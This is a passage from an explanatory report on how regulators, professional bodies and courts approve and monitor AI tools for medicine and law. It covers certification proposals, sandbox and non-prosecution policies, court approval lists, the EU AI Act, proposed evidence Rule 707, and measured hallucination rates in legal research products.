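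Innolitics argues most forcefully for trading some of the study required before sale for monitoring afterward. It says that a study before sale examines one version of a tool on one group of patients, often months before release. Monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted, and it continues when the model or the patients change. Paying for studies before it has any revenue can also bankrupt a small company. Innolitics had already proposed such a trade at an FDA advisory committee meeting in November 2024. The firm helps companies obtain clearance, so its clients would benefit.

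The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) supported a version of this idea in a letter on an earlier FDA request. It warned that existing device rules do not fully account for hallucinations and changes in a model's performance. It suggested that makers could submit detailed monitoring plans in return for a simpler clearance process, 24x7 reported. The association also identified a lack of resources as a barrier to monitoring, which is relevant to the FDA's question about how makers should share the work with hospitals, clinicians and professional societies.

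The main argument against the trade is that patients bear the risk while the maker gathers the evidence. Suppose a tool gives a dangerous answer to one question in 1,000. A test of 300 questions before sale has a 74% chance of missing the problem. If doctors then ask the tool 50,000 questions a day, it will give about 50 dangerous answers a day. Clinicians who review 300 random answers a month have the same 74% chance of finding nothing in the first month. They would need to review about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer.

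Monitoring a tool after sale can cover far more of its answers than a test before sale, but it works only if someone grades those answers accurately and bad results have consequences. A company with paying customers has more to lose by withdrawing a tool than one that has not yet launched it, so the FDA would need to decide in advance which results would force the company to restrict or withdraw the product. A staged release like Utah's could limit the number of patients exposed while reviewers look for errors.

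Shadow deployment could reduce the conflict between the two positions, because the maker sees real questions before anyone acts on the tool's answers. The Chamber asked the FDA to give examples of when such a trial would produce reliable enough evidence. A shadow trial could not replace all later monitoring, since the tool, its users and medical advice would keep changing.

Lenz doubts that the FDA will require less evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterwards. The agency has already said in guidance on high-risk and new types of device that data collected after sale may resolve remaining questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to accept less evidence on that basis. Lenz also thinks the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers.

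The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The agency does not appear to have followed up with draft guidance by early December 2026, so makers of these tools still have to use the existing routes to market.

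## Who has proposed certifying AI tools for lawyers and people without lawyers?

In most US states, a company that sells software that gives legal advice may be breaking the law, even if the advice is correct. These states let only licensed lawyers do legal work for other people, and anyone else who does it commits the unauthorized practice of law. Bar associations campaigned for these rules in the early twentieth century, arguing that they protected the public from bad advice. But more than 75% of civil cases in state courts now involve at least one side without a lawyer, according to *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* (Bednarz, Byram and colleagues, 2026). Some reformers therefore want states to exempt AI tools that pass a test, so that a certificate would give a company permission to sell a legal tool, as it does for a medical device.

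### Why developers might want a certificate

States define the practice of law differently. In Georgia, only licensed lawyers may give legal advice or provide any legal services, while in Alaska people violate the ban on unauthorized practice only if they claim to be lawyers, according to *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025), a policy paper from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC). Colorado's rules expressly cover anyone who owns a website or bot that interactively offers services involving legal judgment. In New York, some violations are felonies.

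Most states let anyone give legal information but only lawyers give legal advice, which applies the law to one person's facts. Saying that tenants can defend an eviction by showing that the landlord ignored repairs is information, while telling a particular tenant to use that defence and file it by Friday is advice. This distinction discourages developers from building the most useful tools. Bednarz and colleagues report that use of the Los Angeles Superior Court's traffic assistant more than tripled after the court redesigned it to look up each person's citation. A family law chatbot that had no access to the facts of a case was only 60% accurate, too unreliable for the court to release.

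Regulators rarely enforce these rules, and cases often start with a complaint from a lawyer rather than an unhappy customer. Still, a developer can't know whether someone will sue. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging unauthorized practice of law, among other things. Bednarz and colleagues call it the first such suit over a general-purpose AI tool.

Some states exempt legal software from their rules against practicing law without a license, without testing its answers. Texas requires only a clear notice that the product does not replace a lawyer. North Carolina lets websites generate documents from a customer's answers if a local lawyer has reviewed every blank template. This review works for templates because the lawyer can read all the possible wording beforehand. A lawyer can't do that for a language model, which writes new text each time.

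### Bonardi and Branting's framework

Bonardi and Branting (2024), in *Certifying Legal AI Assistants for Unrepresented Litigants*, propose that regulators of the legal profession exempt tools whose accuracy an outside body has certified. Mia Bonardi was a research attorney at the Supreme Court of Guam, and Karl Branting was a computer scientist who had built legal AI systems since the 1980s. Their process has five steps:

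1. The certifier lists the tasks with which people representing themselves need help, such as identifying a remedy or drafting a court document.
2. For each task, it chooses a public dataset, a measure of performance and a minimum score.
3. The developer shows that its tool reaches the minimum on every task it will offer.
4. When someone asks a question, a program called a classifier works out which task the answer requires. If the tool has no certificate for that task, it tells the user so instead of answering.
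5. After release, the developer compares users' questions with the test questions and reports large differences. The certifier monitors performance and updates the tests.

A tool could therefore be certified to draft a tenant's reply to an eviction claim, but not to predict who will win. This gives the tool something like a medical device's intended use, even though people can type anything into it. But this depends on the classifier. If it mistakes "Should I move out before the hearing?" for a request for general information, the tool may give advice that nobody has tested.

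Bonardi and Branting prefer this approach to enforcing a distinction between information and advice. They point out that even a search engine's ranking of one case above another is a kind of advice. They also see no reason to require AI tools to be perfect, since nobody needs a perfect score on the bar exam to become a lawyer.

### Do the scores show that the help is correct?

Bonardi and Branting illustrate their framework with three minimum scores: an f-measure above 0.95 for predicting a court's decision, a BLEU score of 85 for drafting a document, and a completion rate of 90% for interviewing a user. A tool could reach all three and still give bad legal help.

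The f-measure combines precision (P) and recall (R) using the formula 2PR/(P + R). If a tool predicts which plaintiffs will win, precision is the share of its predicted winners who win, and recall is the share of actual winners it identifies.

Debt collection cases show how the f-measure can mislead. According to NCSC, courts enter default judgments in as many as 95% of these cases, usually because the debtor never responded. If collectors win 95 of 100 cases, a program that always predicts a win for the collector, without using any facts of the case, has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 1. Its f-measure is about 0.97, which is high enough to pass.

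Bonardi and Branting recommend another measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, when one outcome is much more common than the other. By the usual convention, the program above would score zero on it. But even an accurate prediction may not help. A debtor who is told "you will probably lose" may not respond to the claim, although responding might have changed the result.

BLEU, a metric developed for machine translation, measures how closely a text's wording matches a reference text. It calculates what share of the text's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also appear in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score if the text is too short.

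Suppose the reference is a 100-word reply to an eviction claim, in which the tenant "denies" owing rent. A tool produces the same text but replaces "denies" with "admits". If that word is near the middle and no phrases repeat, the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences are 99/100, 97/99, 95/98 and 93/97, which gives a Bleu score of about 97. The draft passes easily even though it concedes the case, while a draft that denied the debt in different words might fail.

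A score of 85 is also unrealistic for text that a tool writes freely. In the paper that introduced Bleu, a human translator scored about 35 on the same scale when compared with four reference translations. A tool could reach 85 on a court form with mostly fixed wording, but most of that score would come from copying the form. The errors that matter would be in the names, dates and defences.

Bonardi and Branting also list perplexity as a measure for drafting. It shows how well a language model predicts each next word of a text, so fluent, familiar writing scores well. The "undue burden" test for abortion laws has been overruled, but a statement of it might still score very well because judges repeated it for thirty years.

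The completion rate is the share of conversations in which a tool finishes its task. A tool that interviews tenants might complete its form without asking about repairs, because the form has no field for them. A tool could also finish 90% of its interviews and still have a serious problem if most of the unfinished ones involved people who speak little English.

Scoring each task separately can also make the whole service look better than it is. Bonardi and Branting identify six core tasks. If a tool did each one correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, only about 74% of people who needed all six would get error-free help.

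The framework can also use other measures. For example, a certifier could have lawyers check each draft for wrong dates, missing defences and unsupported statements, and fail any draft with an error that could lose the case. This would test legal help much better than automatic scoring does, but it would cost far more.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

To choose a minimum, Bonardi and Branting compare the benefit of correct advice with the harm of incorrect advice. Let A be the average benefit, B the average harm and α the share of answers that are correct. The tool does more good than harm if

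αA > (1 − α)B, or equivalently α > B/(A + B).

If a right answer does as much good as a wrong answer does harm, the tool needs to be right more than half the time to do more good than harm. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm, the tool needs to be right more than two thirds of the time. By this reasoning, a 95% minimum makes sense if a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm.

A and B are difficult to estimate. Bonardi and Branting suggest valuing correct advice at what a lawyer would charge for it, and acknowledge that the harm is harder to estimate. The harm depends partly on what people would have done without the tool. A tenant who would have ignored an eviction claim may lose nothing by following bad advice, while one who would have called a legal aid office could lose a home. A tool that is equally accurate for both groups might therefore help one and harm the other.

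The formula also lets gains for some people outweigh losses for others. If wrong answers do four times as much harm as right answers do good, a tool that is right 81% of the time passes, even though 1,900 out of 10,000 users would get wrong advice.

Bonardi and Branting describe three levels of rigour. The strictest requires measured values of A and B, the middle one accepts best-case and worst-case estimates, and the loosest requires only that the developer disclose the tool's accuracy. They concede that disclosure alone can't justify any particular minimum.

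### The public datasets

Bonardi and Branting match their six tasks with existing datasets to show that such tests are possible. The match is often poor:

| Task | Dataset they suggest | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Giving general legal information | JEC-QA | Questions from China's judicial exam |
| Finding out a person's goals and facts | LawBench Consultation | Requests for legal help, with answers, mainly under Chinese law |
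| Identifying a remedy | Learned Hands, part of LegalBench | Descriptions of legal problems by non-lawyers, labelled by topic |
| Judging whether the facts support a claim | SARA | Questions about US tax statutes |
| Predicting the outcome | More than 30 datasets | Past cases from various courts |
| Drafting a court document | BUILDNyAI | Indian court judgments, with each part labelled |

No one could use these datasets to certify a tool for tenants in Ohio. LawBench tests whether a tool can answer questions, but this tool would need to ask them. The drafting dataset contains judgments, not the documents people file to start or defend a case.

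Bonardi and Branting acknowledge that most legal datasets concern lawyers' work, and that a test for one state may be unreliable in another. They want courts and legal aid groups to share anonymised records so that researchers can build better datasets. But covering six tasks in ten areas of law across 50 states would require 3,000 test sets, and someone would have to update them whenever the law changed.

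Their certifier would include experts from legal technology companies, universities and ethics bodies. If the certifier had not yet chosen a dataset for a task, a developer could start by proposing the one it had used to build its tool. This is a serious weakness, because the tool would be tested on questions its developers had already worked with. Public datasets carry a similar risk, since the underlying model may have been trained on the answers. In its discussion paper, the FDA takes a safer approach by asking for graders who are independent of the maker.

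### The British Columbia vote

In July 2026, lawyers in British Columbia voted on a different kind of certificate. Leena Yousefi and Ari Wormeli, of the Vancouver firm YLaw, asked the province's law society, which regulates lawyers, to certify software for legal practice. Lawyers there are already allowed to use AI in their work, so the certificate would have protected them rather than made the software legal.

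The resolution, published in the Law Society of British Columbia's *2026 Annual General Meeting* (2026), covered generative AI tools such as Harvey, ChatGPT and Claude, as well as email, cloud storage and office software. Lawyers who used a certified product as directed would not breach their duties on privilege, confidentiality or control of data "merely by reason of using" it. They could still use uncertified products, and would remain responsible for how they used any product.

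The suggested criteria included security, record ownership, transfers of data abroad and the seller's contract terms. They did not mention accuracy, though one item, "training data and model behaviour", might have led the society to look at a tool's answers. The promised protection did not cover wrong answers, so a lawyer who cited in court a case invented by a certified tool could not have used the certificate as a defence.

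Under the proposal, each certificate would state its basis, its expiry or review date, and whether it applied only to a particular version, configuration, subscription or purpose. The society could withdraw a certificate if circumstances changed. If no product in a category was safe for some purpose, the society would have to announce that and explain why.

Supporters mainly cited cost. According to Mach (2026), in *Lawyers ask BC law society to create certified, ‘safe’ to use list*, Yousefi wrote that "we are lawyers, not privacy engineers" and that most lawyers can't afford an expert to assess every product. Wormeli complained that the society had left thousands of lawyers to decide for themselves, and argued that clients pay for the duplicated work.

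The society's executive director replied that a robust programme would probably need significant resources. Its outside consultants thought certification could have value but would raise "operational, liability, expertise and public confidence issues" that staff should assess first. Fraser MacLean, a lawyer who helped uncover Canada's first known case of AI-invented citations, told Mach that products change constantly and that a list could create "a false sense of security". He suggested compulsory AI training instead.

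At the meeting, Wormeli answered the point about resources by arguing that if keeping up with new products is hard for the regulator, it is even harder for a small firm (Mach, 2026, *Annual LSBC meeting*). This is persuasive for questions that have the same answer for everyone, such as where a company stores its customers' data, but less so for settings that each firm chooses. Training can teach lawyers to check citations, but it would not replace the proposed reviews, because lawyers can't learn from a course what a seller does with their files.

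The resolution failed by 986 votes to 845, with 411 abstentions, according to the Law Society of British Columbia. Only about 10% of the 18,278 people eligible to vote chose for or against, so the result is weak evidence of what the whole profession thinks. Nobody spoke against the proposal at the meeting, and the vote count doesn't show whether opponents disliked certification itself or the broad range of products.

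### Other ways to permit AI legal help

Regulators can allow AI tools without certifying each product. The alternatives to certification differ most in who checks a tool before the public uses it.

| Approach | What the provider gets | Who checks before launch | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | An exemption from the rules on unauthorized practice | The provider | Model wording from NCSC |
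| Non-prosecution policy | A statement that the regulator will usually not act against it | The provider, with a lawyer overseeing quality | Colorado, since September 2025 |
| Regulatory sandbox | Temporary permission under supervision | The regulator | Utah, since 2020 |
| Licence for a law firm | The right to practise as a firm | The firm, after the regulator has reviewed its procedures | Garfield AI in England, 2025 |

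#### Registration, or a narrower rule

The NCSC paper came from a consortium that the centre runs with the Thomson Reuters Institute, whose parent company sells legal AI tools. The paper offers model wording for several reforms. One is an exemption for providers that register with the state, tell users that no lawyer is providing the service, take reasonable steps to test its accuracy, protect users' data and give them a way to report errors. These providers could not disclaim liability. The exemption would not cover general-purpose models that their makers do not market for legal help.

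The paper calls these tools "vetted", but the provider confirms its own compliance, so registration is closer to a manufacturer's declaration of conformity than to certification. The state could investigate complaints and audit providers later.

Another version would exempt providers certified by an independent organisation. This is close to Bonardi and Branting's plan, but the model wording does not specify what the organisation must test, so a state that adopted it would still have to choose the tasks, measures and minimum scores.

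NCSC's most sweeping option resembles Alaska's rule. Companies could give legal advice and prepare documents as long as they did not claim to be lawyers. They would no longer need a certificate to operate legally, so they would seek one only if customers, courts or insurers valued it.

#### Colorado's non-prosecution policy

Colorado's attorney regulator was the first in the country to publish a general policy under which it usually won't act against a provider that meets certain conditions. A lawyer must supervise the work or enforce quality procedures, and users must acknowledge that they are not getting advice from a lawyer. The policy excludes matters that could lead to imprisonment, affect a child's safety or end someone's parental rights.

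The policy sets no minimum accuracy. A provider can lose its protection if it fails to take reasonable steps against invented cases and similar errors, or if its gross negligence harms a customer. The regulator would normally learn of such problems only after release.

The policy is a pilot that could last up to three years, until September 2028. Bednarz and colleagues, who wrote their toolkit to help other states adopt similar policies, stress that the policy gives no legal immunity. Private parties can still sue, and the regulator can change its mind. Colorado enforces its rules only through civil cases, but in states with criminal penalties, prosecutors would have to agree to a similar policy for it to offer real protection.

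They recommend such policies mainly because regulators can adopt them quickly and at little cost. They concede that state-by-state policies could add to the existing confusion, and they call the policies "a bridge, not a destination".

#### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator temporarily lets providers offer services that the ordinary rules would forbid, and monitors the results. Utah's Supreme Court opened one for legal services in 2020 and later extended it to August 2027. Providers report data on their services, including signs of harm to customers, and can lose their permission.

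This produces evidence about real use, which a test on public datasets cannot. According to NCSC, a study of the first five years found little evidence of harm. But by August 2025 no participant had used advanced generative AI to provide services, so the record contains almost no evidence about the tools that Bonardi and Branting want to certify. Utah had also tightened its rules, and the ABA Journal reported in March 2025 that nearly 30 providers might leave.

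NCSC gives two other reasons why sandboxes may struggle. Companies hesitate to invest in a service that may become illegal when the pilot ends, and courts may lack the staff to supervise the pilot. Bonardi and Branting would solve the first problem by making the exemption permanent. Washington and Minnesota were planning sandboxes in 2025, while Ontario and several other Canadian provinces already had them.

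#### Garfield AI

In May 2025, England's Solicitors Regulation Authority announced that it had authorised Garfield AI as a law firm. Garfield uses a language model to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, starting with a letter to the debtor. The authority said Garfield was the first firm it had authorised to provide legal services through AI.

Before approving the firm, the regulator asked how the firm would check the quality of its work, protect confidential information, avoid conflicts of interest and manage hallucinations. The system is not allowed to propose case law, which the regulator considered a high-risk area, and it needs the client's approval for each step. Named solicitors are accountable for what it produces.

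The regulator licensed the firm rather than a version of its software, so the firm can replace its language model without a new licence. Its solicitors have to make sure that the replacement works. This avoids much of the difficulty that medical device makers face with updates, but clients have no published error rate, and they have less assurance if the solicitors check the system poorly.

American states could not simply copy this decision because most of them bar non-lawyers from owning law firms, which would rule out many technology companies. England also lets non-lawyers give legal advice, as Bonardi and Branting note, so a chatbot that only gives advice there doesn't need a licence like Garfield's.

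## How are AI tools approved for use by courts?

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out invented material in them. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order misquoted the law and referred to four people who did not appear in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey, ruling in a securities case against the drug company CorMedix, relied on quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions and reported that courts had let lawsuits proceed when they had dismissed them.

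Senator Charles Grassley, the committee's chairman, asked both judges what had happened. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, a search tool that answers questions with links to web pages, to help draft the order from public information about the case. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. Both judges said their chambers had mistakenly issued an early draft before the usual review. Wingate now has a second clerk check every draft and attaches a printout of each cited case. Neals had previously told staff of his ban on generative AI only verbally and has now put it in writing.

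A list of approved tools might have stopped Wingate's clerk, but probably not Neals's intern, who ignored a complete ban. Courts that approve tools therefore still need someone to check the rulings.

The federal judiciary issued interim guidance on AI on 31 July 2025, about a week after the judges withdrew their rulings. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that the guidance recommends verifying all AI output and warns against leaving decisions to AI. It also encourages courts to consider defining which tasks staff may use locally approved tools for.

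### European rules for judicial tools

The EU has gone further by covering judicial tools in its AI Act. The Act classifies a tool as high-risk if its provider (the developer or seller) intends it to help judges research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. Tools used in a similar way in arbitration or mediation are also high-risk.

As with medical devices, a tool's intended use determines whether it falls in this category. A research tool sold only to law firms is outside it, but the same software can be inside it if sold to judges. A court that adopts a general-purpose chatbot for such work may take on the provider's duties.

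The Act leaves out administrative work that does not affect individual cases. It also exempts otherwise high-risk tools that do only certain limited tasks and pose no significant risk. The examples below show how the rules would probably apply.

| What the tool does for a court | Probable treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests how the law applies to a pending case | High-risk | It helps the judge interpret and apply the law |
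| Removes names from judgments before publication | Not high-risk | The work is administrative |
| Sorts incoming documents by type | Exempt | The task is narrow and procedural |
| Translates the parties' documents | Exempt | It prepares material that the judge will assess |
| Polishes the wording of a finished judgment | Exempt | It improves work that a person has completed |
| Flags a draft award that is unusually high for that court | Exempt if a person reviews the flag | It detects a departure from a pattern |

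These exemptions depend on the type of task, and an exempt tool can still do harm. A translation program that drops the word "not" from a witness statement could change the result of a trial. The provider decides whether its tool qualifies and must record its reasons in case a regulator asks for them. A tool that profiles people, for example by predicting their behaviour, cannot be exempt.

The provider of a high-risk tool must manage its risks, control the quality of its training and test data, keep technical records, and design the tool so that it logs its operation automatically and people can oversee it. The tool must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions, but the Act sets no minimum score. Courts' duties include assigning trained people to oversee the tool and assessing its effects on fundamental rights before they first use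 it.

Providers of judicial tools carry out the conformity assessment themselves. They check their own quality system and technical documents, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. No notified body examines the evidence, although one had to do so for Prof. Valmed, the answer tool for doctors. The CE mark on a judge's research tool therefore means that the maker has declared that it meets the requirements, a claim regulators can investigate later.

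None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments delayed them until 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Some tools already in use may have longer, because the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply.

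In December 2018 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, published an ethical charter on AI in courts. The charter suggested that independent experts could certify and audit the methods AI tools use, and that public authorities could grant certificates and review them regularly. The Council's commission on the efficiency of justice studied whether such a scheme was feasible in 2020 but did not launch one. In 2023 it adopted an assessment tool that leaves developers and users to check court AI systems against the charter themselves.

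### Lists of permitted tools

Some court administrations have made their own lists of approved AI tools. This keeps the choice within the judiciary, which matters because a government that chose judges' tools might influence their rulings.

New York's state courts adopted an interim policy in October 2025 under which judges and staff may use generative AI products only if the courts' technology division has approved them. The first list of approved products, which appears in the New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), had six entries, including Microsoft's Copilot Chat, the free version of ChatGPT and a translation program. For products the courts host themselves, approval covers only the hosting arrangement named in the list.

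Approval means a product is "safe to use from a technological standpoint", not that it suits a particular task. Staff may use ChatGPT, for instance, but they may not give it confidential information or any document filed in court, even a public one. The policy also warns that general-purpose programs are unsuitable for legal research. If Neals's intern had done the same thing in a New York court, the intern would have been using an approved product for an unsuitable task.

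The New York courts considered legal research tools separately. In the summer of 2024, nearly 100 judges, lawyers, clerks and librarians tried four of them and filled in a survey. Most supported buying the AI products from Lexis and Westlaw. They had seen some wrong answers but expected to save more time than they would lose correcting them. The technology division then reviewed the security of both products. Lexis passed, but Westlaw failed because it did not run in a secure government cloud. Its owner, Thomson Reuters, expected to fix this by about the end of 2025.

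A survey can show whether people find a tool useful, but respondents may not notice a wrong answer that looks right. The security review did not address such errors, because it concerned threats to the courts' data. The courts' advisory committee knew from the study by Magesh and colleagues how often these products hallucinated, and the policy tells staff to verify everything.

The New York list also approves products rather than fixed versions. It described ChatGPT as using models "like GPT-4o", although OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default two months earlier. The courts had no system for monitoring how staff used AI, and the committee planned to consider over the next year whether to develop one.

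The High Court of Kerala, in India, adopted a stricter policy for the state's lower courts in July 2025. Judges and staff may use only tools that the High Court or India's Supreme Court has approved, and the policy bars ChatGPT and DeepSeek, according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*. They may not use even an approved tool to reach a finding or judgment, as SpicyIP's *Bench and Bot* (2025) explains. Courts must also log every use and how someone verified the output, Storyboard18's *No AI Verdicts* (2025) reports. Such a log could help a court trace an error to the tool that caused it, while doctors who discover a harmful mistake weeks later may have no such record.

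In Brazil, the National Council of Justice's *Resolution No. 615/2025* (2025) requires the court that builds or buys an AI tool to assess its risk, including its possible effects on fundamental rights, its complexity and its use of sensitive data. The court publishes the assessment on the national platform Sinapses before making the tool available there. It must regularly audit and continuously monitor high-risk tools, and periodically review the others. A national committee can change a tool's risk level or order a further study of its effects.

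The resolution bans some uses, including recognising people's emotions and justifying a decision with a prediction that someone will reoffend. A court that finds discriminatory bias in a tool and cannot remove it must stop using the tool and cancel its registration.

Brazil still relies heavily on each court to judge its own tools. Portulans Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian Courts* (2025) criticises the result, which is many uncoordinated projects that outsiders struggle to supervise. The courts have a strong reason to keep building AI tools, since they received more than 15 million new cases in the first half of 2025.

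### Rule 707 and evidence produced by AI

Courts also encounter AI when one side offers AI output as evidence. American judges generally decide whether to admit such evidence case by case. In federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side presenting an expert to show that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. Expert testimony that relies on AI has to meet the same test.

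The rule does not clearly apply if no expert testifies. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who presents a facial recognition match but merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, writes in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026) that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

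The advisory committee, which Judge Jesse Furman chairs, proposed Rule 707 to close this gap and published it for comment in August 2025. The rule would have applied the four requirements for experts to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a person. It would not have covered the output of simple scientific instruments.

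Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that the term, taken literally, covers a computer printout. It also feared that the rule would encourage people to offer unreliable evidence, presumably by giving them a recognised way to do so without an expert. Furman's committee replied in a draft note that it did not intend to encourage this, and that a party ordinarily could not meet the rule's requirements without an expert.

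Commenters disagreed about whether courts needed a rule. Some wanted to wait because they saw no problem yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, answered that lawyers were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Commenters also disagreed about whether to require an expert every time. Supporters of a more flexible rule argued that unbiased validation tests could show that a system is reliable.

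The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026. The new version covers only "artificial intelligence" and requires notice to the other side. It ordinarily requires an expert but lets a judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The draft note suggests that judges ask whether:

- the training data represent the population involved in the case
- someone has validated the system in similar circumstances
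- anyone can reproduce or audit the output
- evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system
- the other side has had enough information about how it works

A judge should usually exclude evidence from an AI system if nobody can explain how the system reached its result, although validation studies showing a low error rate could overcome that objection.

A judge who asks these questions can catch mismatches that a general approval would miss. Suppose a face-matching program is accurate on clear passport photographs, but the police used it on a blurred night-time video. A certificate based on the photographs would reveal little about whether the match was correct, but a judge could ask for tests on similar videos. However, the defendant may need an expert to challenge the match and be unable to pay for one. Two judges could also reach opposite conclusions about the same program.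 And since Rule 707 concerns evidence, it would not apply to the tools judges use for their own legal research.

In May, the committee decided not to publish the new version of the rule for comment. It planned to have technology experts and lawyers examine the draft in the autumn, and Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) gave the date of that session as 15 October. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules. The committee does not appear to have published a new draft by early December 2026.

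### What approval of breath testers left out

Courts have decades of experience with breath-alcohol testers, which are simpler than AI tools and which governments approve in advance and defendants then challenge in court. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has published standards for these testers since the 1970s and lists the models that meet them. Its laboratory tests compare a machine's readings with known concentrations of alcohol, and check whether temperature, vibration or acetone, which some people have on their breath, changes the readings. Many states then run their own approval schemes. If the police used an approved model and followed the required procedures, prosecutors can usually present the result without calling an expert to explain the technology.

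The federal tests measure how a model performs in the laboratory. They don't include a review of its source code, and they can't show whether the police later maintained a particular machine properly. Defendants have challenged convictions on both grounds.

In New Jersey, defendants obtained a review of the source code of the Alcotest 7110, a breath-testing machine made by Dräger. Software experts for the two sides disagreed about its quality. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the state's Supreme Court found the machine generally reliable but ordered Dräger to fix a programming error that could produce a wrong result when a driver gave a third breath sample. The court also required the state to recalibrate the machines every six months, because their sensors can drift.

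Ten years later, in *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the same court ruled on Alcotest machines that had not been properly calibrated. The police sergeant responsible for calibrating them in five counties had skipped a required check of the test solution's temperature with a specially certified thermometer. The court held that results from the affected machines were inadmissible. The error may have affected 20,667 people's tests, even though the model was still approved and nobody had altered its code.

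Massachusetts had a similar experience with a newer Dräger model. In 2017 a judge heard evidence about its source code and found the machine reliable, but found the state laboratory's calibrations unreliable before September 2014, when the laboratory had no adequate written procedures. Defence lawyers later learned that the laboratory had withheld hundreds of records of failed or incomplete calibrations. In 2023 the state's highest court excluded nearly eight years of results from criminal cases, which allowed about 27,000 people to challenge their convictions.

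Source code litigation was useful in New Jersey, where it exposed the error. In Minnesota, years of argument over another machine, the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, ended in 2012, when the courts found that its alcohol readings were reliable. But they also found that, with one version of the software, the machine's report that a driver had not blown enough air was not reliable on its own. This mattered because the police could treat an inadequate sample as a refusal to take the test, which is a crime in Minnesota.

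Reading the code would reveal much less about a language model, because its behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers set during training. Maintenance is a closer parallel, because two courts could use the same approved research tool with different document collections, instructions and settings. If one court failed to load new judgments, the tool could remain on the approved list and still give judges the abortion test that the Supreme Court overruled in 2022.

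## How often do retrieval-grounded tools err?

The study by Magesh and colleagues, which New York's court advisers knew about, tested legal research products as they were in spring 2024. Few public tests have followed, and they differ in their questions, tools and scoring, so their error rates can't simply be ranked.

### Three legal products in 2024

Magesh and colleagues publicly registered their 202 questions before the test so that they could not later choose the ones that suited a conclusion. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice books. Seventy were about law that depends on the place or date, such as points on which federal appeals courts disagree. Thirty asked for simple facts, like who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a mistake about the law that the tool was meant to correct.

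The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only practical guides by the company's editors. They also tested GPT-4 without retrieval. Thomson Reuters refused them access to the Westlaw tool three times and granted it only after the researchers released their first results.

The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained any false statement or any citation that did not support its claim. A true answer that covered only part of the question still counted as correct. Another grader, who knew only the written rules, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

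| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% | 175 words |

Incomplete answers include refusals and ungrounded answers. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI across all the questions, but only because it rarely gave a complete answer. Almost half of its complete answers were wrong or misgrounded.

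Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between Lexis and Westlaw. With 202 questions, the 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 22% for Lexis+ AI and about 27% to 39% for Westlaw's tool. Answer length may explain part of the gap, because a longer answer makes more statements and a single false one fails the whole answer. All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4.

The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions and don't claim that lawyers get false answers at these rates in daily work. But the tools were most accurate on the questions with a built-in mistake and less accurate on the types that most resemble lawyers' real research.

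### Where the errors came from

The three products show which documents they retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare those documents with the answers and infer what went wrong. The table shows the share of each tool's hallucinations that each cause contributed to. Many hallucinations had more than one cause.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
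| The source did not apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread or misused a source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

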